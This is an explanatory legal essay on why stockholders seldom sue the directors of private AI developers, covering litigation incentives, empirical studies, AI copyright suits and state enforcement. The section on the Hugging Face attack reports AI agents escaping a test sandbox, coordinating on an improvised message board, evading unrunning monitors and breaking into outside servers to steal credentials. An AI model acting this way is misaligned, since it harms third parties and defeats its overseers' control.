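MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that technical jobs at OpenAI pay more than $500,000 a year. An employee earning $500,000 who put the chance of losing a year's pay at one in ten would face an expected loss of $50,000. The suit would make financial sense for that employee only if the company stood to recover more than $100 billion. Unvested stock adds to the potential loss, because employees normally forfeit it when they leave, and a dismissed employee can wait years to recover losses under the whistleblower laws.

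Former employees have less to lose because they no longer have a salary or unvested stock at the company, though they may worry about how their next employer will react. A former Anthropic employee who still owns stock from before the listing probably has the lowest r of any insider at the three companies, because they can sell on Nasdaq without the company's help and know something about the company before it listed. With $5 million of stock, they could bring a balancing claim as well as an oversight claim. Their expected gain would be only about $130 at the offering valuation, so they would still need a reason other than money to give up their time.

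### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Employees do sue when they would receive any recovery themselves. Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of the first members of its post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports that he sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his allegation that he repeatedly told his supervisors xAI was not prioritising safety in developing Grok. Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present his safety concerns to its leaders.

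Kim's allegations could also support an oversight claim. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor, disregarded that expectation. If warnings stopped at Ba, a stockholder could argue that xAI had no working system for bringing them to its directors. But Kim's account would help Musk deny acting in bad faith, because it describes Musk asking for the safeguards that Ba allegedly refused to put in place.

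Kim instead claims retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks damages for himself. He says he warned that neglecting safety would almost certainly lead xAI to break the law. That claim fits section 1102.5, which protects reports of lawbreaking. He could not have relied on SB 53, because it took effect after his dismissal.

If an employee in Kim's position has a one in ten chance of winning $1 million and a lawyer who takes 40%, the expected gain is $60,000. That is about 250 times what the OpenAI employee with $5 million of stock could expect from a derivative suit. The company has already fired the employee in Kim's position, so it has lost its main means of retaliation.

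Eight former SpaceX employees also sued over their own treatment after the company fired them over an open letter criticising Musk. Lieff Cabraser's *SpaceX Complaint* sets out claims against SpaceX and Musk, including harassment, discrimination, whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination. An employee with such a claim has a further reason not to add a derivative suit, because Delaware judges may reject a derivative plaintiff who is using the company's claim as leverage in a personal dispute.

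Employment suits can still produce evidence for other stockholders. If Kim's case goes ahead, his lawyers can demand internal emails and chat messages that a stockholder normally cannot get under section 220, and some may become public at trial. If the case settles first, as employment cases often do, they will probably stay private.

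## Which suits have been filed and which have not

Court records contain few derivative suits on behalf of private companies, as would be expected if those companies lack willing plaintiffs. Since 2024, shareholders have sued the directors of several listed technology companies over AI, but no such suit against the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is known. However, shareholders of other private companies have sued their boards, and a shortage of plaintiffs is only one possible reason for the difference between listed and private companies.

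### Counts at public and private companies

*The Public and Private Faces of Derivative Lawsuits* (Robert Thompson and Randall Thomas, 2004) covers all the derivative suits that shareholders brought in Delaware's Court of Chancery in 1999 and 2000. There were about 40 a year, counting suits about the same dispute as one. Around 80% involved public companies, according to Cox and Partnoy's *Introduction* (2019) to a symposium on Thomas's work. That left roughly eight a year across all of Delaware's private companies, and Thompson and Thomas concluded that derivative suits play "little role in the governance of these firms".

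About a third of the few suits at private companies ended with some relief for the company or its shareholders, compared with 28% at public companies. There were too few private-company cases for the difference to mean much, but the results don't suggest that judges were harder on them, so the shortage of these suits seems to arise before anyone reaches a court.

Shareholders of private companies did sue, but mostly on their own behalf rather than the company's. Excluding cases that combined both kinds of claim, they brought three direct suits for every derivative one. Thompson and Thomas suggested that this reflects Delaware's preference for letting the owners of small companies settle their relations by contract. The ratio also fits the financial condition for suing, because a shareholder who wins a direct suit keeps the money.

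Erickson (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom*, read the full records of 182 derivative suits from July 2005 to June 2006 in the federal courts, which earlier researchers had neglected. Public companies accounted for 141 of the suits (77.5%), close to the Delaware share, and these suits had little in common with those involving private companies.

| | Public companies | Private companies |
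|---|---|---|
| Suits | 141 | 41 |
| With a pension fund or other financial institution as plaintiff | 19% | None |
| With one of the company's directors or officers as plaintiff | None | 37% |
| Median number of defendants | 12 | 3 |
| Median number of directors among them | 9 | 1 |
| Alleging a conflict of interest other than insider trading | 10%, leaving out suits over stock options | 71% |

More than 90% of the public company suits accused directors of poor oversight or something close to it, although Erickson had to infer the type of claim in many complaints. The private company suits were mostly disputes over self-dealing, and 19 of the 41 named no directors. A suit accusing a whole private board of ignoring a danger would have been unusual in her sample.

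In her data, ten law firms took part in nearly three quarters of the public company suits and in none of the private ones. Some of their clients sued repeatedly. One, Robert Garber, testified that he had brought more than 25 derivative suits, and a federal judge found him "appallingly ignorant" of them. A plaintiff like Garber has an r close to zero because he has no tie to the company that it could use against him. In more than a third of the private suits, by contrast, the plaintiff helped run the company and so probably knew its affairs firsthand.

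These totals understate how rarely anyone sues on behalf of a private company. The United States had roughly 5,000 listed companies at the time and more than five million corporations in all. Erickson's public suits involved 126 companies, about one in 40 of those listed, while her private suits involved 45, fewer than one in 100,000 private corporations. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most private corporations have only one or two owners and no outside shareholder who could sue. Neither study isolates large private companies with hundreds of shareholders, which would be the best comparison for an AI developer.

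Researchers also disagree about how much good these suits do. Thompson and Thomas found that roughly 30% of Delaware suits brought relief, and that when shareholders recovered money, the amount usually far exceeded the lawyers' fees. Erickson found that few federal suits brought the company a meaningful sum. More often, companies agreed to change how they ran their boards in ways she thought unlikely to help shareholders, and the lawyers still collected substantial fees. Cornerstone Research's *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes 2023 Review and Analysis* (2024) similarly found that when derivative suits accompany securities class actions, settlements that pay the company money remain much less common than those that only change its governance. The shareholders of a private company may therefore lose less than the raw counts of suits imply.

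Choi, Erickson and Pritchard point out in *Piling on?* that private companies seldom face securities class actions, so suits under state corporate law may matter more for deterring misconduct there. If shareholders of a listed company file no derivative suit, there may still be other cases about the same events, but at a private company the derivative suit may have been the only one shareholders were likely to bring.

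### Suits over AI at listed companies

Shareholders have brought at least six sets of derivative suits over AI at listed companies since 2024. Five, all filed in 2026, concern the data the companies used to train AI models.

| Company | Date | Court | Plaintiff | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 13 June 2024 | Delaware Court of Chancery | A pension fund and two individuals | Musk founded xAI to compete with Tesla, and the board let him |
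| Adobe | 24 April 2026 | Federal court, northern California | A shareholder | Directors knowingly allowed training on pirated books |
| Microsoft | 30 June 2026 | Federal court, western Washington | A shareholder named Anderson | Directors backed OpenAI although it trained on copyrighted work without a licence |
| Apple | August 2026 | Federal court, California | A stockholder | Directors knowingly allowed the use of copyrighted material |
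| Alphabet | 11 November 2026 | Federal court, northern California | Phil Rosen | Directors allowed training on pirated works and people's voiceprints |

The sixth company is the chipmaker Nvidia, whose board and senior executives faced a similar copyright suit by August 2026. As of early December, there was no known ruling in any of these cases on whether directors had breached their duties.

The first derivative suit against Adobe's leaders set the pattern for the rest. Copyright holders had sued Adobe for training a small language model on datasets that included Books3, a collection of pirated books. A shareholder then sued the chief executive and 13 other current and former directors and officers, claiming that the stock fell more than 25% after the first copyright case, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on the liability of directors and officers. The complaint alleges that the defendants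 adopted an unlawful plan and intended to ask for forgiveness later. The shareholder seeks damages for Adobe and changes to its governance. A second derivative suit against Adobe's leaders followed within weeks.

Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes the suit over Apple as resting on the same theory. The Alphabet complaint is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026) reports that it names 13 directors and officers, including the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and accuses Google of extracting voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech. The allegation described in Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* resembles the second form of oversight claim, in which directors receive warnings and ignore them. Rijo's *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*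 (2026) explains that Rosen also ties these risks to Alphabet's $169.6 billion in share buybacks. Plaintiffs in such cases usually argue that the company overpaid for its stock because investors did not know about a problem.

The accusation of lawbreaking strengthens these derivative suits, but the companies' small losses so far weaken them. Walker Newell of the insurance broker Gallagher noted in August 2026 that most of the copyright cases were still pending and that the massive liability predicted for the companies had not occurred. He compared the derivative suits to placeholders. The cost of defending a copyright case is probably too small a harm to justify a derivative suit.

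Plaintiffs filed most of the complaints in federal courts, perhaps partly because of the claims they added. In the Adobe and Microsoft cases, they allege violations of section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which prohibits misleading statements in the documents a company sends to shareholders before a vote. Only federal courts can hear that claim, and some require plaintiffs to prove only negligence, which is much easier to prove than bad faith. Section 14(a) generally covers only companies with registered securities, so a shareholder of a typical private company could copy the rest of the Adobe complaint but not the section 14(a) claim.

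The Tesla suit is about loyalty rather than safety, and loyalty claims did best in Thompson and Thomas's study. The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund, Daniel Hazen and Michael Giampietro accused Elon Musk of taking for himself an opportunity that belonged to Tesla, which had long described itself as an AI company. They said he had moved staff and scarce Nvidia chips from Tesla to his other businesses, and they asked the court to make him hand his stake in xAI to Tesla. They sued in Delaware on the day Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company to Texas. They probably could not bring the same suit today, because Tesla has since adopted a 3% minimum shareholding for such suits.

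Each of these six companies had potential plaintiffs with nothing to lose by suing. Alphabet's directors also faced a derivative suit over privacy in September 2026 from a police pension fund, the Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026). Two unconnected shareholders sued the same board within about two months.

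Insurance exclusions could reduce the number of such suits even at listed companies. The D&O Diary reports that some insurers have developed exclusions for AI-related claims, though strong competition for customers makes restrictive terms hard to impose for now. If insurers succeed, R will shrink to what the directors can pay from their own assets, and fewer law firms will find the cases worth financing.

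### Suing an investor's board instead

The Microsoft suit involves a private AI developer indirectly, through its investor. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors & officers* reports Anderson's claim that Microsoft's leaders breached their duties by investing in OpenAI and giving it the computing power to train on unlicensed work. Anyone who owns Microsoft stock could make this kind of claim without owning any part of OpenAI. Public shareholders of Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia could try to bring similar claims over Anthropic. SoftBank's directors could also be sued, since Japanese law generally lets a shareholder of a listed company sue after holding stock for six months, for a very small court fee.

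The defendants in a suit by this route are the investor's directors, and any money recovered goes to the investor. A double derivative suit would not let the plaintiff reach OpenAI's directors either, because it depends on the parent's power to make its subsidiary sue, and Microsoft does not control OpenAI. The plaintiff also cannot inspect OpenAI's board minutes, only whatever OpenAI has sent to Microsoft.

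An oversight claim over safety would be even harder. The plaintiff would have to show that Microsoft's directors knowingly ignored a danger to Microsoft from a model that another company built. OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in one recent quarter, so the plaintiff could argue that OpenAI's safety had become a central risk for Microsoft too. Microsoft's directors would answer that they had no seat on OpenAI's board and no power to stop a release.

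Such a suit could still lead directors to ask a $250 billion customer for regular safety reports, and to record that they asked, because they might have to explain how they supervised it. But directors could also protect themselves by learning less. If a warning that reaches Microsoft's board creates a duty to respond, Microsoft's lawyers may prefer that OpenAI not share its warnings with Microsoft.

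The Tesla plaintiffs used a similar route to reach xAI, through a listed company with the same chief executive. They complained that xAI was taking business from Tesla. They would have gained if Tesla had built the same technology just as quickly, so their interests differed from those of someone worried about Grok.

### The record at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

By early December 2026, news reports and published court decisions had revealed no derivative suit against the directors of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI for failing to oversee the business, and no court case by a stockholder seeking to inspect any of the three companies' records. Bongiorno and colleagues found that no Delaware court had ruled on AI oversight, but someone could have sued without a court having ruled.

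A filed derivative suit would be hard to hide. Reporters follow these companies closely, Delaware requires a public version of a confidential complaint within days, and a settlement needs a judge's approval after notice to the other stockholders. A case in a little-watched state court could escape attention for longer. Erickson excluded state courts outside Delaware from her estimate because researchers could search few of their dockets.

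Disputes that never reach a court can stay secret indefinitely. A stockholder may have demanded board minutes from Anthropic and received them under a promise of confidentiality, or threatened to sue and then sold their shares to a buyer the company found. Arbitration would also leave little trace. Readers can therefore use the public record to judge whether stockholders have sued, but not whether they have made private demands.

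An absence of suits is fairly weak evidence because the three developers have spent only about ten years between them as private companies with stockholders (almost six at Anthropic, three at xAI and one at OpenAI Group). In the year Erickson studied, about one in 40 listed companies faced a federal derivative suit. At that rate, the chance of seeing no suits in ten years of company history is nearly four in five. Companies this large and controversial attract more litigation than the average listed company, so the expected number of suits is higher, but probably not by enough to make their absence conclusive.

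Each of the three developers has had at least one event that would normally lead to a suit, and what happened after those events is more revealing.

No **Anthropic** stockholder is known to have sued, although the stockholders had the clearest loss in the industry and a judge had found the company's conduct unlawful. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Newell knew of no other developer that had reached a large settlement. Adobe's shareholders sued over a similar practice before Adobe had paid copyright holders a comparable amount.

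The absence of a stockholder suit over Anthropic's settlement is the best evidence that the lack of public shareholders matters. Anthropic had been a Delaware corporation with stockholders throughout, so some of them had standing to sue, and no ownership minimum applied. But they may have had other reasons not to sue. The court's findings concerned the company, and a plaintiff would have needed to show what the directors knew. Anthropic's valuation had also tripled in the six months before the settlement, to $183 billion. The payment was less than 1% of that, and few investors were inclined to complain.

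The claim may not have expired. The downloads took place in 2021 and 2022, and the authors sued in August 2024. Delaware courts can pause the three-year limitations period while a wrong is hidden, so a stockholder from those early years might have until August 2027. The public shareholders who arrived in November 2026 are the most likely to want to sue, but they bought their stock too late to bring this claim.

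**OpenAI** has faced suits since August 2025 from families who say that ChatGPT encouraged a relative's suicide. Listed companies attract derivative suits over physical harm to outsiders. The D&O Diary mentions one against Uber's board that followed extensive litigation over sexual assaults. At OpenAI, however, the first of the deaths came before the October 2025 restructuring, and until then the business had no ordinary stockholders. The rules on standing are enough to explain why nobody filed a derivative suit over the deaths.

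**xAI** came under investigation in several countries in January 2026 after users used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. Its stockholders had about a month before the merger with SpaceX ended their ability to bring an ordinary derivative suit. Few plaintiffs could have inspected the company's records and written a complaint in that time.

Anthropic is the only developer whose stockholders had a known loss, a legal right to sue and enough time to do it, and one case cannot prove much about the whole industry.

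The record at listed companies also supports few conclusions about grave risks. Alphabet develops frontier models through Google and has had public shareholders since 2004. Its shareholders have sued over copyright, voiceprints and privacy, but none of the AI suits described here accuses directors of ignoring the danger that a model might cause mass harm. This suggests that having many potential plaintiffs is not enough to enforce oversight of catastrophic risk. Plaintiffs' lawyers probably wait until a company has lost money, because even at a listed company, a risk that has not yet caused damage gives them nothing to recover. Newell thinks that they cannot easily get excited about a bad event that does not directly harm the business.

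### Private companies whose shareholders did sue

The leading modern oversight case came from a private company. After the 2015 listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, a stockholder named Jack Marchand used section 220 to obtain the company's board records. He sued in 2017, using the minutes to detail what the directors had failed to discuss. The Court of Chancery dismissed his complaint in 2018, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019, and the parties settled in 2020 for $60 million.

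Part of the appeal concerned whether Blue Bell's 15 directors could fairly judge a claim against two of the company's executives. The answer depended on one director, W. J. Rankin, a retired finance chief. The family that ran Blue Bell had hired him decades earlier, promoted him and led a campaign that raised $450,000 for a college building named after him. The court doubted that he could vote to sue a member of that family. Directors of private companies often have such long personal ties, which can make futility easier to show than at a listed company with many outside directors.

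Blue Bell's stockholders had also suffered an obvious loss. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants, laid off more than a third of its staff and ran so short of cash that it had to accept new investment that diluted existing stockholders. Two investors in a related Blue Bell partnership, Mary Giddings Wenske and Thomas Hunter Giddings, brought another derivative suit over the same outbreak, and in 2018 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss it. A serious enough failure at a private company can therefore lead more than one investor to sue.

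Blue Bell's smaller size also made a suit more worthwhile. If Blue Bell was worth $500 million, an investor with $1 million of stock owned 0.2% of it, and that investor's share of a $60 million recovery was $120,000 before legal fees. At Anthropic, the same recovery would be worth $40 to an investor with $1 million of stock at the offering valuation. Blue Bell had also been in business since 1907. A company that old tends to have shareholders who inherited their stock or whose families bought it long ago, and who have no job or contract there to lose. The AI developers have had only a few years to acquire such shareholders, and the nearest equivalent is their former employees.

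Lenza McElrath, a former Uber software engineer, brought a derivative suit against Uber's directors while the company was private. He had already brought a class action over its treatment of employees' stock options. The derivative suit accused the directors of approving the 2016 purchase of the self-driving start-up Otto without properly examining whether its founders had taken files from Google. Waymo's trade secrets case had already exposed much of the evidence. Waymo's case ended in February 2018, about two months after McElrath filed the derivative suit, with Uber giving Waymo stock worth about $245 million.

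McElrath lost in the Court of Chancery in 2019 and in the Delaware Supreme Court in January 2020. Before approving the purchase of Otto, Uber's board had heard a summary of the investigation into the company and discussed the risk that Google would sue. The directors may have been careless in not asking for the full report, but the courts saw no bad faith, so most of the board could have impartially considered a demand that Uber bring the suit itself. An AI developer's directors could expect the same protection even if they heard only a summary of a safety evaluation before approving a release.

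The most recent example involves the AI chip company Groq, which has no connection with xAI's Grok. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports that two former stockholders accuse Groq's directors and a former officer of improperly handing the company's technology and engineers to Nvidia. In a reverse acqui-hire, the buyer hires a company's staff and licenses its technology instead of buying the company. The plaintiffs say Groq's board held no stockholder vote and did not properly try to get the best price.

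Groq's former stockholders would normally fail the continuous ownership rule in a derivative suit, so at least part of their claim is probably direct. If the court agrees that Groq's owners should have received 10% more, the difference is $2 billion, and the former stockholders would collect their shares of it themselves, which gives them an incentive to sue. They also have no further business with the board, which has already sold the company's main assets.

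Shareholders in these three companies could point to an event that had cost the company or its owners a large sum, and much of the evidence was available from regulators, another lawsuit or the terms of a deal. Shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly lacked these advantages. McElrath and the Groq plaintiffs had also left their companies, so the boards had little hold over them. Only Marchand's suit succeeded as an oversight claim, and it took three deaths, a national recall and unusually empty board minutes.

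The suits also show that private status does not stop shareholders from suing. It remains uncertain how many claims like Marchand's go unfiled, because a shareholder who decides against suing leaves no record.

### Other explanations for the difference

Public and private companies differ in more than their shareholders. Lawyers who sue a listed company's board can watch its share price and often reuse research from a securities class action, which accompanied most of the public company suits in Erickson's study. At a private company, they would have to do the research from scratch.

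According to Newell, some fast-growing private companies also buy little insurance for their directors relative to their valuations, because they expect few claims. That lowers R and makes a suit less attractive to a law firm, even one that has found a client. Newell attributes listed companies' greater exposure partly to their dispersed ownership, which makes willing plaintiffs easier to find, and partly to the large sums at stake. He expects the risk at private companies to rise as trading in their shares brings in more owners. At OpenAI and Anthropic, bans on unapproved transfers have held back the growth in the number of owners.

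Directors of listed and private companies may also behave differently. If private boards with a few well-informed investors watch for danger more carefully, they should face fewer suits. The studies cannot test this because they count complaints, not failures of oversight. It is equally possible that private boards fail more often and escape notice.

The 2026 listings will provide a better comparison than the older studies. Anthropic and SpaceX now have public share prices and published accounts, but SpaceX's 3% ownership minimum leaves almost no shareholders able to sue. If both companies suffer similar accidents and steep falls in their stock, and only Anthropic's directors face a derivative suit, the most likely reason will be that more of Anthropic's shareholders are eligible to bring one. Until then, the absence of a shareholder suit over Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is the strongest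 single piece of evidence that private ownership kept a plausible claim out of court.

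## Attorneys general, the OpenAI Foundation and other enforcers

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI for failing to control its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. An oversight claim could cover the same events, which took place when OpenAI Group already had stockholders. No stockholder has publicly brought such a claim.

State attorneys general, a donor, injured users and campaign groups have taken OpenAI to court. None needed to own its stock to sue. But they were enforcing other duties, and none sought to make directors repay the company. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have internal power over directors, though neither has used it to sue.

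### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and other public sources. From 12 May, agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

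About 700 agents then took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

A stockholder could argue from this history that OpenAI had no working system for bringing warnings to its directors. But staff seem to have made the decision of 27 June, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what its directors had heard by then. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes. If the directors knew nothing, they could not have consciously ignored a warning, and the committee's existence would help them rebut the claim that they had set up no system.

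### California's complaint

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, he sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and up to 100 unnamed parties in San Francisco Superior Court. The unnamed parties are a standard placeholder in California that lets a plaintiff add defendants later.

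Much of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns oversight. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, yet removed their safeguards during testing and did not monitor the models properly. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. The complaint blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

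The complaint rests on two California laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict controls and constant monitoring.
- The law of public nuisance lets the state act against conditions that endanger the community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

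The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and abatement (an order to remove the danger). Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how the judge counts violations. If each of a million misled users counted as one violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

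OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

Nuisance law is a less certain basis for a case like this than consumer protection law. California's courts have accepted nuisance claims against manufacturers, and three former makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle one. But those companies had promoted a product that was already in people's homes. OpenAI can argue that a risk of future attacks by software in testing is different, and that the company has since fixed the faults.

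### Why California's suit is not an oversight suit

The complaint names no director. Bonta does not claim that anyone owes OpenAI money, and the company would pay any penalty itself. The loss would fall on all its stockholders, including the Foundation, but not on the directors personally. In a successful derivative suit, the directors or their insurers would pay the company.

The two cases also require different proof. California alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, but the law generally attributes employees' knowledge to their company, and the Unfair Competition Law does not always require proof of intent. Bonta could win based on what OpenAI's engineers and managers did, even if the board was unaware of it. A stockholder would have to show that the directors themselves knew about the conduct or made no good-faith effort to find out.

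Other states have used similar laws. Boone counts at least eight that were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and its dangerous advice to adults. Florida's suit of 1 June goes further than California's by naming Sam Altman personally. It has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks damages as well as penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Altman might therefore have to pay something himself, but the money would go to Florida, not OpenAI. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena over what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight" in the Hugging Face attack.

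People outside government can use some of the same laws. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes a 34-year-old Californian who says OpenAI nearly caused his death. He is suing Altman and three OpenAI entities for damages and a court order requiring safeguards for other users.

Four campaign groups sued all the leading American developers in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups ask only for an injunction. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law, and they must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet that test if it had to spend its own resources countering the practice, so the groups could plausibly have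 standing. Their suit is the only one of these that covers all three developers' businesses.

### The 2025 restructuring agreements

Charities have no stockholders to protect their purpose, so state attorneys general supervise them on the public's behalf. This gives California and Delaware a second source of authority over OpenAI. Both states' attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because it changed what a charity owned and controlled. They let it proceed in October 2025 after OpenAI made 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain traces these concessions to OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California and Delaware's statement of no objection.

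The most important concession for oversight is that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule is much stricter than the balancing duty, which lets a director weigh a danger to the public against profit and choose profit.

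Stockholders are unlikely to enforce a rule that requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests. The agreements leave enforcement mostly to the Foundation, which appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to a model or stop its release. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources its mission reasonably requires, and publish an annual report on its progress towards that mission.

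The attorneys general can check whether OpenAI keeps these promises. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. California's memorandum is a signed agreement, so Bonta could presumably ask a court to enforce it. If OpenAI broke its commitments to Delaware, that state's attorney general could presumably withdraw the statement of no objection and challenge OpenAI's actions. Neither official can vote OpenAI's shares, choose its directors or directly block a model.

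Charity law gives the attorneys general a stronger power that does not depend on the agreements. They can sue a charity's directors for breaching their duties and ask a court to remove those directors. A case accusing the Foundation's directors of failing to supervise OpenAI Group would be the closest public equivalent of an oversight suit. Any money recovered would go to the Foundation. Neither state had brought such a case by early December 2026, and the two laws cited at the top of California's complaint are not charity laws.

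Bonta may have preferred a consumer protection claim because it is easier to prove. A charity case would need evidence about what individual directors did, and OpenAI has resisted giving the state information. California's AI safety law, SB 53, may also have been a poor fit. It penalises developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, but OpenAI's SB 53 framework mainly covers released models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models still in testing.

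Not For Private Gain's September assessment found some evidence that the Foundation was doing its job. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the company had not pushed back.

The rest of the assessment is more critical. The Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had no publicly known staff to help it oversee the company, even though the safety committee consists of part-time board members. OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director would join Kolter in sitting only on the Foundation's board. After ten months it had not named one and had instead added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

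OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI promised in August to update it. The campaign has criticized the restructuring and used only public information, so the committee may have done more than the campaign could see. Its most useful recommendation is that OpenAI publish when the committee learned of each safety incident, which a stockholder bringing an oversight claim would also need to find out first.

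Outsiders can urge an attorney general to act but cannot force one to. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). In May 2026 a coalition that includes the Economic Security Project asked him for an independent valuation of those assets and a review of whether the OpenAI Foundation's governance guards against conflicts of interest.

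### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit is the main example of a private person trying to enforce the duties of OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it roughly $38 million. He sued in federal court in August 2024, accusing Sam Altman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. The claims that went to trial in 2026 included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

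Musk owned no OpenAI stock, and Delaware does not let donors sue a charity's directors for breach of duty, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains. He relied on trust law instead. If someone gives money for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms, the gift can create a charitable trust. Many states let the person who created such a trust sue to enforce it. The judge accepted that Musk's case was strong enough to go to a jury.

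Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. The jury found that he had waited too long to sue, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. It also does not bar a state from bringing its own case, because neither the California nor the Delaware attorney general was a party.

The trial still produced evidence that OpenAI had not published. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports former directors' testimony that Altman had misled them. Kolter's account of the safety committee also came from the trial. Both are relevant to oversight because directors can respond only to warnings that reach them.

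Few people could bring a suit like Musk's against OpenAI. He had given the nonprofit a large sum in its early years, could pay for years of litigation and no longer had a relationship with OpenAI to protect. He also owned a competitor, which let OpenAI answer anything he said about its mission by pointing to his commercial interest. Anthropic and xAI were founded as businesses, so they have no donors in his position.

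### The OpenAI Foundation as a plaintiff

The Foundation could bring a derivative suit on OpenAI Group's behalf now. It has owned stock since the restructuring, so it meets the ownership rules for a suit over the July attack, and its stake is many times the 2% needed for a balancing claim. It also has a right to information that other stockholders lack, because Kolter attends OpenAI Group's board meetings.

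The obstacle is that the two boards overlap almost completely, so nearly all the Foundation's directors would be voting on whether to sue themselves. Kolter alone could not outvote them. He might try to sue on his own as a Foundation director, since directors and the attorney general are typically the only people who can enforce duties at a nonprofit. But the Delaware Supreme Court has refused to let directors who own no stock sue on behalf of an ordinary company, and it might treat a charity's directors the same way.

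The Foundation has no financial reason to sue either. With a 26% stake, it could expect about $10.4 million from the illustrative suit after the lawyers' share. Not For Private Gain puts the value of the Foundation's holding at close to $200 billion, so a suit that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation almost $2 billion. Because the Foundation owes its duties to a mission, it could properly sue at a loss. But if its board wanted to protect the mission, it could stop a dangerous release or replace the directors responsible, and either would work faster than a lawsuit.

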